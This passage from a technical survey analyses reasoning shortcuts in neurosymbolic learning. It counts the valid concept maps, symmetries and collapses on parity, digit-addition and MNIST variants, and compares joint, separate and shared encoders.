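For the car this gives 3! × 1! = 6. The symmetries form a *group*, which means doing nothing is a symmetry, every symmetry has an inverse, and carrying out one symmetry after another gives a symmetry. If the training data have complete support and the encoder is joint, the group contains exactly the invertible valid maps.

With incomplete data, the invertible valid maps need not form a group. Take two-bit parity, where the label is whether the bits differ, and suppose the data contain only (0, 0) and (0, 1). Exchanging (0, 0) with (1, 1) fits the data. Exchanging (1, 1) with (1, 0) also fits, since neither vector occurs. But doing the first exchange and then the second sends (0, 0) to (1, 0), which has the wrong label.

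### Relabelling names and values

Some symmetries only rename the concepts, the values of a concept, or both. In the car example, the only such symmetry apart from the identity swaps the names "red light" and "pedestrian", which works because the order of the two conditions in an "or" does not matter. In digit addition, a joint network can use the outputs meant for the left digit to hold the right digit and vice versa. Marconato and colleagues use this case in their 2026 overview to show that the names in a logic program need not match what the network learns. Renaming the digit values does not work for addition with complete data, because it would have to raise every left digit by a fixed amount and lower every right digit by the same amount, and some digits would then fall outside the range from 0 to 9.

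Three-bit parity has more symmetries of this type. Reordering the bits never changes the number of ones, and there are six orders. Flipping two bits never changes the parity, and there are three pairs to choose from, plus the option of flipping none. Combining the reorderings and flips gives 6 × 4 = 24 symmetries.

Most symmetries have no such description. One symmetry of three-bit parity exchanges 000 with 011 and leaves the other six vectors unchanged. To learn it, a network would have to flip the second and third bits when the first bit is 0 and the other two agree, and report all the bits correctly otherwise. The table gives the number of symmetries of each type, and each count includes the identity.

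| Task | Symmetries of names and values | All symmetries | All valid maps for a joint encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 2 | 6 | 27 |
| Two-bit parity | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Three-bit parity | 24 | 576 | 65,536 |
| Two-digit addition | 2 | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |

The symmetries of names and values are few, but they limit how often training can find the intended concepts. A network's output units usually start with random weights drawn from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Exchanging the units for two concepts, or reversing the sign of the weights for one bit, therefore gives an equally probable starting point. The symmetries also leave the training loss unchanged, so every starting point that leads to the intended concepts has an equally probable counterpart that leads to the relabelled ones. On three-bit parity, the intended map can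 then appear in at most one run in 24 on average, which fits the 2023 experiments, where every parity run learned a shortcut. On addition, a joint network can learn the intended digits in at most half of its runs.

In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained a network on pairs of digit images. The two concepts were whether each digit was odd, and the label was whether the two concepts differed. The same network processed each image separately, so the only available shortcut was to call every odd digit even and every even digit odd. The network learned this shortcut in 11 of 20 runs, close to the predicted even split.

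### Maps that merge concept vectors

In three-bit parity, each class contains four concept vectors, and 4! = 24 of the 256 maps from a class to itself are invertible. Over both classes, this gives 24 × 24 = 576 symmetries among the 65,536 valid maps, or fewer than 1%. The other 64,960 are *collapses*, which send at least two concept vectors to the same one.

Symmetries make up a smaller share of the valid maps as the classes grow. Half of the functions on a class of two vectors are invertible. The share is 22% for three vectors, 9% for four and about 0.04% for ten, the size of the largest class in digit addition.

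For a joint encoder with complete support, symmetries still determine whether a task is ambiguous. The number of symmetries, the product of the |C_y|!, equals 1 only if every class has a single vector, which is also the condition for the identity to be the only valid map. But this number is a poor guide to how much ambiguity there is or which solution a network will learn. For certain actions, the driving networks that Marconato and colleagues trained in 2023 produced the same output for every vector, the most extreme collapse possible.

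The two types of map also need different remedies. Marconato and colleagues proved that requiring the network to reconstruct its input, with concepts and style kept separate, rules out exactly the maps that merge two concept vectors that occur in the data. On three-bit parity, this requirement would remove all 64,960 collapses and none of the 576 symmetries.

### Mappings as solutions of a constraint problem

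In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino study relabellings of values. They use one neural output for each kind of image, such as n₀ for images of a 0 and n₁ for images of a 1. A *mapping* φ assigns each output a value from a set of concept values, and every training example adds a constraint on φ. When labels are sums, a 1 beside a 2 has the label 3, so φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) must equal 3. A valid mapping satisfies all the constraints, and φ\* is the intended one. Because φ gives an image of a 1 the same value whatever is beside it, this setup describes a network that processes each image separately with the same weights.

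The theory focuses on *bijective* mappings, which use every value exactly once. Any two such mappings differ by a permutation of the values, so every shortcut of this kind is a reversible relabelling.

The simplest permutation exchanges two values and leaves the rest unchanged. A set of constraints has the *discrimination property* if no such exchange turns a valid mapping into another valid mapping. The paper's MNIST-Half task uses the digits 0 to 4 and the four sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Exchanging the values 2 and 3 still satisfies the third sum, but the constraints rule it out because the fourth sum becomes 3 + 4, which is 7 rather than 6.

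Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without bijective shortcuts must have the discrimination property. Suppose that φ\* is the only valid mapping. Since φ\* uses every value, exchanging any two values produces a different mapping, which therefore cannot be valid. This is what the discrimination property requires.

The proof is short because the property is only a weak consequence of uniqueness. In practice, the property is useful for showing that a task is ambiguous, since a single valid exchange is enough. For ten digits, there are 45 exchanges to try on the intended mapping, compared with 3,628,800 bijective mappings.

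### Why the discrimination property is not sufficient

The counterexample has three outputs and the values 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require each output's value to be one more than the previous one, counting modulo 3, so that 0 follows 2:

φ(n₁) ≡ φ(n₀) + 1 (mod 3) and φ(n₂) ≡ φ(n₁) + 1 (mod 3).

The intended mapping, written as the values of n₀, n₁ and n₂ in order, is (0, 1, 2). The mappings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the constraints, so there are two shortcuts. The other three bijective mappings, (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0), violate the constraints because their values go down by one modulo 3 at each step instead of up. Exchanging two values in a valid mapping always produces one of these three, so no exchange is valid and the discrimination property holds.

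The shortcuts come from the rotation that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. A test that tries only swaps of two values cannot find such a rotation. It also misses a permutation that makes two swaps at once, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, if neither swap is valid alone.

The example would still have three valid mappings if repeated values were allowed, because φ(n₀) has three possible values and, under the constraints, each of them determines the other two values of φ.

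Whether a task's *constraint graph* is connected is not a reliable test for shortcuts. The graph has a vertex for each output and an edge between two outputs that appear in the same constraint. The modular task has shortcuts even though its graph is connected, since n₀ shares a constraint with n₁ and n₁ with n₂. If a graph is disconnected, each component may be free to rearrange its values without affecting the others, but this is not always so. In MNIST-Half, no constraint links 0 and 1 to the other digits, so the graph has two components, yet only the intended bijective mapping is valid.

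Takemura and colleagues also consider the whole group of value symmetries, which they define as the permutations that turn every valid mapping into a valid mapping. They point out that a trivial group, with only the identity, does not guarantee a unique solution, because a permutation may connect two valid mappings without preserving all of them. For example, a task may have the values 0, 1 and 2 and a single training pair, an image of a 0 beside an image of a 1, with the label "the second digit is larger and the sum is odd". The valid bijective mappings are (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The rotation turns the first into the second, but it turns the second into (2, 0, 1), which violates the label. Only the identity keeps both mappings valid, so the group is trivial, but the task is still ambiguous.

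This gap comes from missing data. If every pair of digits occurred in training, the valid bijective mappings would form a group. If that group were trivial, it would contain only the intended mapping. Takemura and colleagues leave open which combination of connected constraints and strong constraints would guarantee uniqueness in general.

### The four-node example

Their introductory example has four outputs, the values 0 to 3 and the intended mapping (0, 1, 2, 3). There are two constraints:

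φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

The constraint graph has two components, one made up of n₀ and n₃ and the other of n₁ and n₂. Eight bijective mappings are valid.

| φ(n₀), φ(n₁), φ(n₂), φ(n₃) | Values on n₀ and n₃ | Change from the intended mapping |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 and 3 | None |
| (0, 2, 1, 3) | 0 and 3 | Exchanges 1 and 2 |
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | 3 and 0 | Exchanges 0 and 3 |
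| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3 and 0 | Exchanges 0 and 3, and 1 and 2 |
| (1, 0, 3, 2) | 1 and 2 | Exchanges 0 and 1, and 2 and 3 |
| (2, 3, 0, 1) | 2 and 1 | Exchanges 0 and 2, and 1 and 3 |
| (1, 3, 0, 2) | 1 and 2 | Rotates 0 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 0 |
| (2, 0, 3, 1) | 2 and 1 | Rotates 0 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 0 |

Each component of the disconnected graph can exchange its two values independently, which gives the first four rows of the eight mappings. The other four arise because the components can also trade their pairs of values, with 1 and 2 going to n₀ and n₃, and 0 and 3 going to n₁ and n₂. There are two ways to distribute the pairs and two orders within each pair, so the total is 2 × 2 × 2. Takemura and colleagues attribute all eight mappings to the independent exchanges within components.

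The trade is possible because both sums equal 3. If the constraints were φ(n₀) + φ(n₁) = 1 and φ(n₂) + φ(n₃) = 5, the graph would still have two components, but only 0 and 1 add up to 1 and only 2 and 3 add up to 5, so four bijective mappings would remain. The number of shortcuts therefore depends on the arithmetic of the constraints as well as the shape of the graph.

The paper also states that adding the constraint φ(n₁) = 1 reduces the eight valid mappings to four, which mixes two counts. The constraint forces φ(n₂) to be 2. If the mapping must be bijective, only 0 and 3 are left for n₀ and n₃, in either order, so two mappings remain, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), as the paper's appendix states. If values may repeat, (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1) are also valid, which makes four, but the starting number is then 4 × 4 = 16, not eight.

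One more label, such as φ(n₀) = 0, leaves only the intended mapping under either count. The modular task needs only one label in total. A label rules out the symmetries that move the labelled value. Apart from the identity, every rotation of the values 0, 1 and 2 moves all three, so one label rules out all the others. In the four-node example, exchanging 0 and 3 leaves 1 in place, so a label for n₁ cannot rule out that exchange.

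### Orbits and confusion sets

The *confusion set* of a concept vector contains every vector to which some valid map can send it. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf interpret confusion sets as *orbits*. The orbit of a vector under a group of symmetries is the set of all vectors that those symmetries can turn it into.

Their framework is homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which a collection includes its members and the ways in which two members count as the same. A symmetry of the knowledge is one of these ways. The results about shortcuts concern finite collections, and Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf note that these results need only ordinary group theory.

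In their main experiment, a network reads a single digit from 0 to 5. K maps 0 to one label, 1 and 2 to a second, and 3, 4 and 5 to a third. The group has 1! × 2! × 3! = 12 symmetries. The orbit of 0 contains only 0, the orbit of 1 is {1, 2} and the orbit of 3 is {3, 4, 5}. The orbit–stabiliser theorem gives the size of an element's orbit as the number of symmetries divided by the number that leave that element in place. Four of the 12 symmetries leave 3 in place, because 1 and 2 can be swapped or not, and 4 and 5 can be swapped or not, so the orbit of 3 has 12/4 = 3 members.

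Orbits lead to a simple rule for how uncertain a network should be. If a symmetry turns 3 into 4, the labels provide no evidence for one over the other. A distribution that the symmetries leave unchanged must give all members of an orbit the same probability. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf obtain it by averaging a trained network's output over the group G:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | x), summed over every g in G.

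After averaging over the symmetries, a network that was certain of a 3 gives 3, 4 and 5 a probability of one third each. The probability of every label stays the same, because each symmetry only moves probability within a label class. Across 20 trained networks, averaging reduced the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) on the digits 1 to 5 from 0.588 to 0.013, while label accuracy remained at 0.996. The method received the correct group, which in this task follows directly from K, so the result does not show that the group can be inferred from data.

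### When the two coincide

Valid maps need not be invertible, although Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe the relabellings that preserve the output as invertible. Their digit task has 1¹ × 2² × 3³ = 108 valid maps, of which only 12 are invertible. The orbits still equal the confusion sets, because a single exchange can turn any member of a label class into any other. Collapses add many maps but no new values that a given digit could take. Orbits and confusion sets are also equal for every task with a joint encoder and complete support, provided that the group contains all the rearrangements within the label classes, because the orbit and the confusion set of a vector are then both its whole label class.

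A smaller group can give orbits that are too small. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf suggest finding the group by running symmetry-detection software on a graph that encodes the rules. If the graph represents the car's rule by its individual concepts, the software will find the exchange of "red light" and "pedestrian". The orbit of "red light only" is then {"red light only", "pedestrian only"}, and "both" is alone in its orbit. But the confusion set of "both" is the entire "stop" class, and the faulty car reports "red light only" when both are present. Averaging over this group would leave the network confident about a vector it may be misreading. This problem does not arise in three-bit parity, because flipping pairs of bits can turn any even vector into any other even one.

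Label accuracy does not reveal a symmetry group that is too small. In a further test with the same 20 networks, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf averaged only over the exchange of 1 and 2. The calibration error on those two digits fell from 0.492 to 0.005, but the error on 3, 4 and 5 did not change, and label accuracy was still 0.996. Label accuracy did fall when the group was too large, to 0.835 when they added 0 to the orbit of 1 and 2, and to 0.478 when they treated all six digits as interchangeable.

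When a network reads each object with the same weights, its confusion sets may not be the orbits of any group. In MNIST-Half, for example, if different digits may be read as the same value, there are two shortcuts besides the intended mapping. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and the other reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. The confusion set of 3 is {1, 2, 3}, but that of 1 is {1}. No group could produce these sets, because if a symmetry takes 3 to 1, its inverse takes 1 to 3. The only symmetry among the three mappings is the identity, so a test based on orbits would wrongly classify all five digits as identifiable.

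MNIST-Half also shows that a search among bijective mappings can miss every shortcut in a task. It has only one valid bijective mapping, but it also has two shortcuts that assign the same value to different digits, which ordinary training does not prevent. Takemura and colleagues argue that restricting the search to bijective mappings loses nothing when the question is whether a task has any shortcuts, since a unique valid mapping excludes the non-bijective ones as well. That is correct only if the mapping is unique among all mappings. In their version of a task that trains on a limited selection of sums of even and odd digits, they found 35 shortcuts, of which only one was bijective.

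Missing data can also make a confusion set larger than an orbit. If the car's training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together, a valid map can send "both" to "neither". No symmetry can do this, because the two vectors have different labels.

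## Which concept combinations the training data cover

For each concept combination g that occurs in the training data, a valid map α must satisfy β(α(g)) = β(g). More maps can be valid when some combinations are missing from the data, because those combinations impose no constraint.

If a few combinations rule out all but the intended concepts, any larger dataset that contains them does too. Takemura and colleagues use this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. For several tasks, they encode only two to eight hand-made examples and treat the number of shortcuts these allow as an upper bound for the full training set.

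### Missing combinations and a joint encoder

With a joint encoder, a covered vector with label y still has |C_y| options, and a missing vector can map to any of the |C| concept vectors. The car example had 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid maps with complete support. If the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together, the vector for "both" has four options instead of three, and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

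Now suppose the images show only empty roads and red lights without pedestrians. These two situations have different labels, but a valid map can still send "red light only" to any of the three "stop" vectors, including the two that never occur in the images. There are now 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 valid maps.

### Two sums and four digits

When one network reads each digit image separately, the equations involve single digits. Write α(4) for the value that the network gives to images of a 4. The toy dataset from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues then becomes

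α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so the network can read the four digits in 60 ways that give the correct sums. Of these, 59 are shortcuts, such as reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The other six digits never occur in the training data, so the network can read them as anything.

A pair of 2s with the label 4 fixes α(2) and therefore α(3), but it leaves all ten solutions for 4 and 5. If the extra pair is instead a 2 and a 4 with the label 6, α(2) determines the other three values, and six solutions remain. With both extra pairs, only the intended solution remains.

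The same reasoning works for any set of sums. Let δ(a) = α(a) − a be the network's error on the digit a. If a and b occur together, their errors must cancel:

δ(a) + δ(b) = 0.

If a network reads 4 as 6, then to get the sums right it must read every digit that occurs with a 4 as two less than its true value, and every digit that occurs with one of those as two more. In the constraint graph, which connects digits that occur together, the error on one digit therefore determines the errors on all the others in its connected component.

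That number must be zero if the component contains a closed route with an odd number of steps. The shortest such route is a digit paired with itself. For example, the sum 0 + 0 = 0 gives δ(0) = −δ(0), so δ(0) = 0. Together, the pairs 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3 also force the errors on 1, 2 and 3 to be zero. The errors are further limited because the network cannot read 0 too low or 9 too high.

### MNIST-EvenOdd

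MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of digit addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. Eight pairs contain only even digits and eight only odd digits. Counting each pair in one order gives eight equations, which Marconato and colleagues wrote out in 2023:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| α(0) + α(6) = 6 | α(1) + α(5) = 6 |
| α(2) + α(8) = 10 | α(3) + α(7) = 10 |
| α(4) + α(6) = 10 | α(1) + α(9) = 10 |
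| α(4) + α(8) = 12 | α(3) + α(9) = 12 |

The two columns share no digits, so each can be solved separately. Choosing α(8) determines the other even digits:

α(4) = 12 − α(8), α(2) = 10 − α(8), α(6) = α(8) − 2, α(0) = 8 − α(8).

All of these must lie between 0 and 9. Since α(4) cannot exceed 9, α(8) is at least 3, and since α(0) cannot be negative, α(8) is at most 8. There are six solutions. For the odd digits, choosing α(9) gives

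α(1) = 10 − α(9), α(3) = 12 − α(9), α(5) = α(9) − 4, α(7) = α(9) − 2,

and α(9) can run from 4 to 9, which again gives six. The table lists them by the size of the error.

| Size of the error | Readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
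| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

Any entry in the middle column can go with any entry in the right-hand column, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 valid maps and 35 shortcuts.

The appendix of the 2023 paper gives 7 × 7 instead, because it excludes 0, 1 and 3 from the ten candidate values for α(8). But 3 works, as the last row of the table shows. The values 2 and 9 do not, because 2 would make α(4) equal to 10 and 9 would make α(0) equal to −1. The solver that Takemura and colleagues used also found 35 shortcuts. The only one-to-one shortcut among them combines the two entries in the last row, and maps every even digit to an odd one and vice versa.

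One extra pair can remove all 35 shortcuts or none of them, depending on which pair it is.

| Extra pair | Condition it adds | Valid maps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | None, since their errors already cancel | 36 |
| 0 and 2 | No error on the even digits | 6 |
| 0 and 5 | Errors of equal size on even and odd digits | 6 |
| 0 and 1 | No errors at all | 1 |

The pairs 0 + 5 and 0 + 1 each join the two components of the constraint graph. With 0 + 5, a network can still exchange even and odd digits and satisfy the constraints. With 0 + 1, a network that reads 0 too high must read 1 too low by the same amount. But in every solution in the table, 1 is either correct or too high, so both errors must be zero. Labels for one even and one odd digit, such as 4 and 9, would also determine every digit in both systems.

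### What trained networks learned from the 16 pairs

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on this dataset, with one network that read each digit image separately. The 6,720 training examples amount to about 420 per pair. The full addition dataset has about as many per pair (about 42,000 examples for 100 pairs), and there the same restriction on the network had removed every shortcut. The table gives each method's mean scores over ten runs, with no steps taken against shortcuts.

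| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Concept scores this close to zero follow from the equations. An error on one even digit implies an error of the same size on all five, and the same applies to the odd digits. A valid map therefore reads all ten digits correctly, exactly five, or none, and 25 of the 36 valid maps read none correctly. If training picked a valid map at random, about three runs in ten would get at least half of the digits right, but the averages are too low for even one of the 30 runs to have done so.

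The networks seem to have tended to learn maps with few distinct outputs. For each method, the paper shows the concepts learned in the run with the best label score, and the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks runs used only three digits. Two of the 36 valid maps do this, one reading every digit as 2, 4 or 6 and the other as 3, 5 or 7. Three is the smallest possible number, because two values a and b can produce only the evenly spaced sums 2a, a + b and 2b, and the labels in the data, 6, 10 and 12, are not evenly spaced. One run per method is weak evidence, but it agrees with the tendency towards collapsed concepts that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues reported in 2025 for the odd-or-even task.

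Some of these networks had not reached a valid map. DeepProbLog's label score of 85.1 is well short of an optimum. Semantic Loss predicts the label with a separate neural layer, so its labels can be correct even when the digits it predicts do not add up to them, and in the run shown the digits did not always add up.

### MNIST-Half

In MNIST-Half, the sum 0 + 0 = 0 fixes α(0) at 0, and 0 + 1 = 1 then fixes α(1) at 1. The other two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, leave one free number d:

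α(2) = 2 + d, α(3) = 3 − d, α(4) = 4 − d.

Takemura and colleagues let the network output only the values 0 to 4. So d cannot be negative, because the digit 4 would become 5 or more, and it cannot exceed 2, because the digit 2 would become 5 or more. Setting d = 0 gives the intended map, and d = 1 and d = 2 give the two shortcuts already described, (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2), each of which merges two digits.

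The number of valid maps depends on the network's output range as well as on the data. A digit recogniser with the usual ten outputs could use any d from −2 to 3, which gives six valid maps, five of them shortcuts. Each shortcut still maps two digits to the same output.

The component with 0 and 1 is fully determined because the data include a pair of 0s, even though nothing connects it to the rest of the graph. The component with 2, 3 and 4 is connected but ambiguous. Adding a pair of 2s with the label 4 would determine it too, because that pair forces d to be zero. Connecting the two components would also work here, because 0 and 1 are already fixed. In MNIST-EvenOdd neither component is fixed, so 0 + 5 connects them but leaves both ambiguous.

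### Covering every label

Since labels are all that the designer of a dataset can normally see, it is tempting to check coverage by looking at the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues, who attribute the shortcuts that remain to commutativity once the training set covers all the sums from 0 to 18, write that processing the two digits separately avoids them. This is correct if "all sums" means all 100 pairs, because every digit then occurs beside itself. It is not correct if each sum merely has to occur once. Consider these 19 pairs, one for each sum:

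0+0, 0+1, 1+1, 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 3+3, 1+6, 1+7, 4+5, 1+9, 2+9, 3+9, 6+7, 6+8, 6+9, 8+8, 8+9, 9+9.

All ten digits and all 19 labels occur. The equations determine every digit except 4 and 5, which occur only with each other. These two can take any values that add up to 9, so ten maps are valid, including one that exchanges 4 and 5. If 0+9 replaces 4+5, every label still occurs, but the data contain no 4 or 5.

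The data can also miss combinations of concepts that each occur often enough on their own. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues list annotations for 7,805 green lights, but only 163 people and 233 cars as reasons to stop. The dataset has about 22,500 frames, of which 16,000 are for training. If people and cars occurred independently, only about two frames would have both, whether the counts refer to the whole dataset or only the training frames.

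### Applying one valid map after another

With complete support, applying two valid maps in succession gives another valid map. The first map sends g to a vector with the same label, and the second preserves that label because this vector is also covered. Under partial support, the first map can send a covered combination to an uncovered one, where no equation restricts the second map, so the composition may not be valid.

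The valid maps can fail to form a group even when the network reads each digit separately, as they did for two-bit parity with invertible maps and a joint encoder. The MNIST-EvenOdd map with an error of 1 on both the even and the odd digits sends the covered pair (4, 6) to (5, 5), which has the correct sum of 10 but does not occur in the data. Applying the map again sends (5, 5) to (4, 4), whose sum is 8, so the composite is not valid. The 36 maps are therefore not closed under composition and cannot form a group. The two one-to-one maps do form a group, since exchanging the even and odd digits twice restores every digit. But this group relates each digit to only one other value, whereas the table allows six readings of each. A count or a confusion set for partial data therefore has to come from the equations, not from a symmetry group.

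### The limits of coverage

Concepts can remain unidentifiable even when the training data cover every concept combination. For three-bit parity and a joint encoder, there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible maps before any training data are considered. Covering a vector reduces its options from eight to four, which halves the number of maps, so 65,536 remain after all eight vectors are covered. No amount of data can separate vectors that share a label unless something else, such as the architecture, links the network's outputs for different vectors.

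A map can also be correct on the whole support and wrong elsewhere, as when the car reports an empty road the first time a red light and a pedestrian appear together. Similarly, a network that reads two digits jointly, trained on every pair except two 7s, can read the other 99 pairs correctly and read two 7s as any of the 100 pairs. In practice, a network that has learned to recognise a 7 beside other digits would probably recognise two 7s, but the training objective does not require it. A network that reads each digit separately gives a 7 the same value whatever is beside it, so if it reads each digit correctly on the covered pairs, it also reads the uncovered pairs correctly.

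These guarantees are for combinations of concepts, and they assume that the network has matched the label distribution on every combination the training data cover. The number of images needed for that is a separate statistical question.

Testing a model on combinations missing from the training data can also expose a shortcut that is consistent with the training labels. The MNIST-EvenOdd map that exchanges even and odd digits gives the wrong sum for 50 of the 84 pairs outside the training data. For example, it reads 0 and 1 as 5 and 6 and answers 11. The map that uses only 2, 4 and 6 is wrong on 76 of the 84. Bortolotti and colleagues included data generators in most tasks of their benchmark suite so that researchers can build test sets from combinations missing from training. These tests need labels but no concept annotations. They don't help with the parity task, where the training data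 already contain every combination.

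## Separate and shared encoders for each object

Even with complete training data, 65,536 maps remain valid on three-bit parity, because a joint encoder can treat each of the eight concept vectors as a separate case. It can read 000 correctly and still read 011 as 101. An encoder that processes each bit on its own cannot do this, because its reading of a bit doesn't depend on the other bits. Processing the bits separately therefore rules out some maps that would remain valid with any amount of data.

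### How many maps each encoder can express

Suppose the input consists of k objects, each with one concept that has m possible values. A joint encoder's concept map can be any function from the mᵏ concept vectors to themselves.

With separate encoders, each object has its own network. The network for the left digit takes only that digit as input, so its output can't depend on the right digit. A map is *factorised* if each learned concept depends only on its own true concept. Such a map consists of k functions, each from m values to m values.

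A shared encoder applies the same network to every object, so a single function describes the whole map.

| Encoder | Candidate maps | Three bits | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | (mᵏ) to the power mᵏ | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 | 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ |
| Separate | (mᵐ)ᵏ | 4³ = 64 | (10¹⁰)² = 10²⁰ |
| Shared | mᵐ | 2² = 4 | 10¹⁰ |

These are the sizes of the set A in the counting formula before labels rule out any maps. Factorisation differs from the statistical independence of predicted concepts given the input, because independent outputs can still each depend on the whole image.

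### Addition

With separate encoders, let α₁ be the function for the left digit and α₂ the function for the right digit. Complete coverage requires

α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b

for all 100 pairs. The pair 0 + 0 gives α₁(0) + α₂(0) = 0, and since neither value can be negative, both are zero. The pairs a + 0 then give α₁(a) = a, and the pairs 0 + b give α₂(b) = b. Only the identity remains, compared with about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps for a joint encoder. Exchanging the two digits is no longer possible either, because the left network would have to report a digit that it cannot see.

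A shared encoder is a special case of separate encoders, so the identity is again the only mapping allowed. Marconato and colleagues proved this in 2023 using pairs of equal digits, for which 2α(c) = 2c and so α(c) = c. Their proof assumes that both digits have the same function, but the result also holds when the functions can differ.

Sharing a network reduces the number of pairs the training data needs. With separate networks, the smallest set that rules out every reading except the correct one has 18 pairs. One such set contains 0 + 0, 9 + 9, and 9 paired with each digit from 1 to 8 in both orders. With a shared network, nine pairs are enough, such as 1 paired with each of the other nine digits. If the network read 1 too low, it would have to read every other digit too high to keep the sums correct, which is impossible for 9. If it read 1 too high, it would have to read 0 as a negative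 number.

### Three-bit parity

Each separate network can compute four functions of its bit. It can output the bit unchanged, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The two constant functions are not valid. For example, if the first network were constant, 000 and 100 would produce the same concept vector, although their labels differ. Each network must therefore keep or flip its bit, which leaves eight of the 64 candidate maps. An odd number of flips changes the parity, so only the four maps with an even number of flips are valid. One flips no bits, and the other three flip the first and second bits, the first and third, or the second and third.

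A shared encoder applies the same map α to all three bits. Flipping all three changes the parity, and the two constant functions produce the same label for every input, so only the identity remains. The vectors 000 and 001 are enough to establish this, because an even label for 000 forces α(0) = 0 and an odd label for 001 then forces α(1) = 1. With separate encoders, the four maps that flip either no bits or two bits remain even if the data cover all eight vectors.

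Flipping every bit preserves parity when the number of bits is even, so a shared encoder leaves two valid maps, the identity and the flip, for two or four bits. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues contrasts two-bit parity with the sum of two bits, for which a shared encoder leaves only the identity.

### Which shortcuts survive separate encoders

The argument against constant functions also applies to other tasks. Suppose that two situations in the training data differ only in the value of one concept and have different labels. The networks for the other concepts give the same outputs in both. If the remaining network did too, the model would infer the same label for both situations and get one wrong. Separate encoders that fit the training labels therefore cannot merge two values of a concept if the training data contains such a pair for those values.

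If coverage is complete and the knowledge makes every difference in value affect some label, every valid map is therefore invertible. This rules out all collapses and leaves only the symmetries that rename the values of individual concepts. Three-bit parity has 24 symmetries of names and values, but only the four that flip an even number of bits are compatible with separate networks.

| Label, with complete coverage | Joint | Separate | Shared |
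|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the first digit is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second | about 6 × 10¹⁵⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity of two bits | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 27 | 1 | not applicable |

Comparing two digits gives only three labels, so a joint encoder has far more valid maps than it has on addition. But separate encoders have only one, which leaves every digit unchanged. Equal digits must receive equal readings, so both encoders compute the same function. That function must also preserve the order of the ten digits, and with only ten values available, only the identity does. The number of valid maps for a joint encoder is therefore a poor guide to the number for separate encoders.

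In the car example, suppose one network saw only the traffic light and another only the pavement. The label "go" for an empty road would force each network to output "no" when its concept was absent. A pedestrian on an otherwise empty road could then lead to "stop" only through the pedestrian output, which would rule out the faulty car's reading. A shared encoder makes no sense here, because the two concepts are different properties of different objects.

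Sharing a network can also help when the label doesn't depend on one of the objects. In MNLogic, a task in the benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, the objects are images of zeros and ones and the label is the truth value of a random logical formula. One of their example formulas is (c₁ ∨ c₂) ∧ (c₁ ∨ ¬c₂), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It is true exactly when c₁ is true. With separate networks, the second network can map 0 and 1 to concept values in any of the four possible ways, because its output never affects the label. A shared network has to classify the first image correctly, so it also classifies the second correctly.

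All of this assumes complete coverage. On MNIST-EvenOdd, for instance, even a shared encoder leaves 36 valid maps.

### What "disentanglement" refers to

The literature usually calls these restrictions *disentanglement*, and the word does not always mean the same thing. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define a model as disentangled if and only if its concept distribution factorises:

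p(C | G) = Π p(Cⱼ | Gⱼ), over every concept j,

where G is the vector of true concepts and C the vector of learned ones. Separate encoders satisfy this definition. But the paper implements disentanglement by predicting every concept with the same network, and its analysis of disentangled parity uses one function α for all three bits. That is a shared encoder, which is a stronger restriction than the definition requires.

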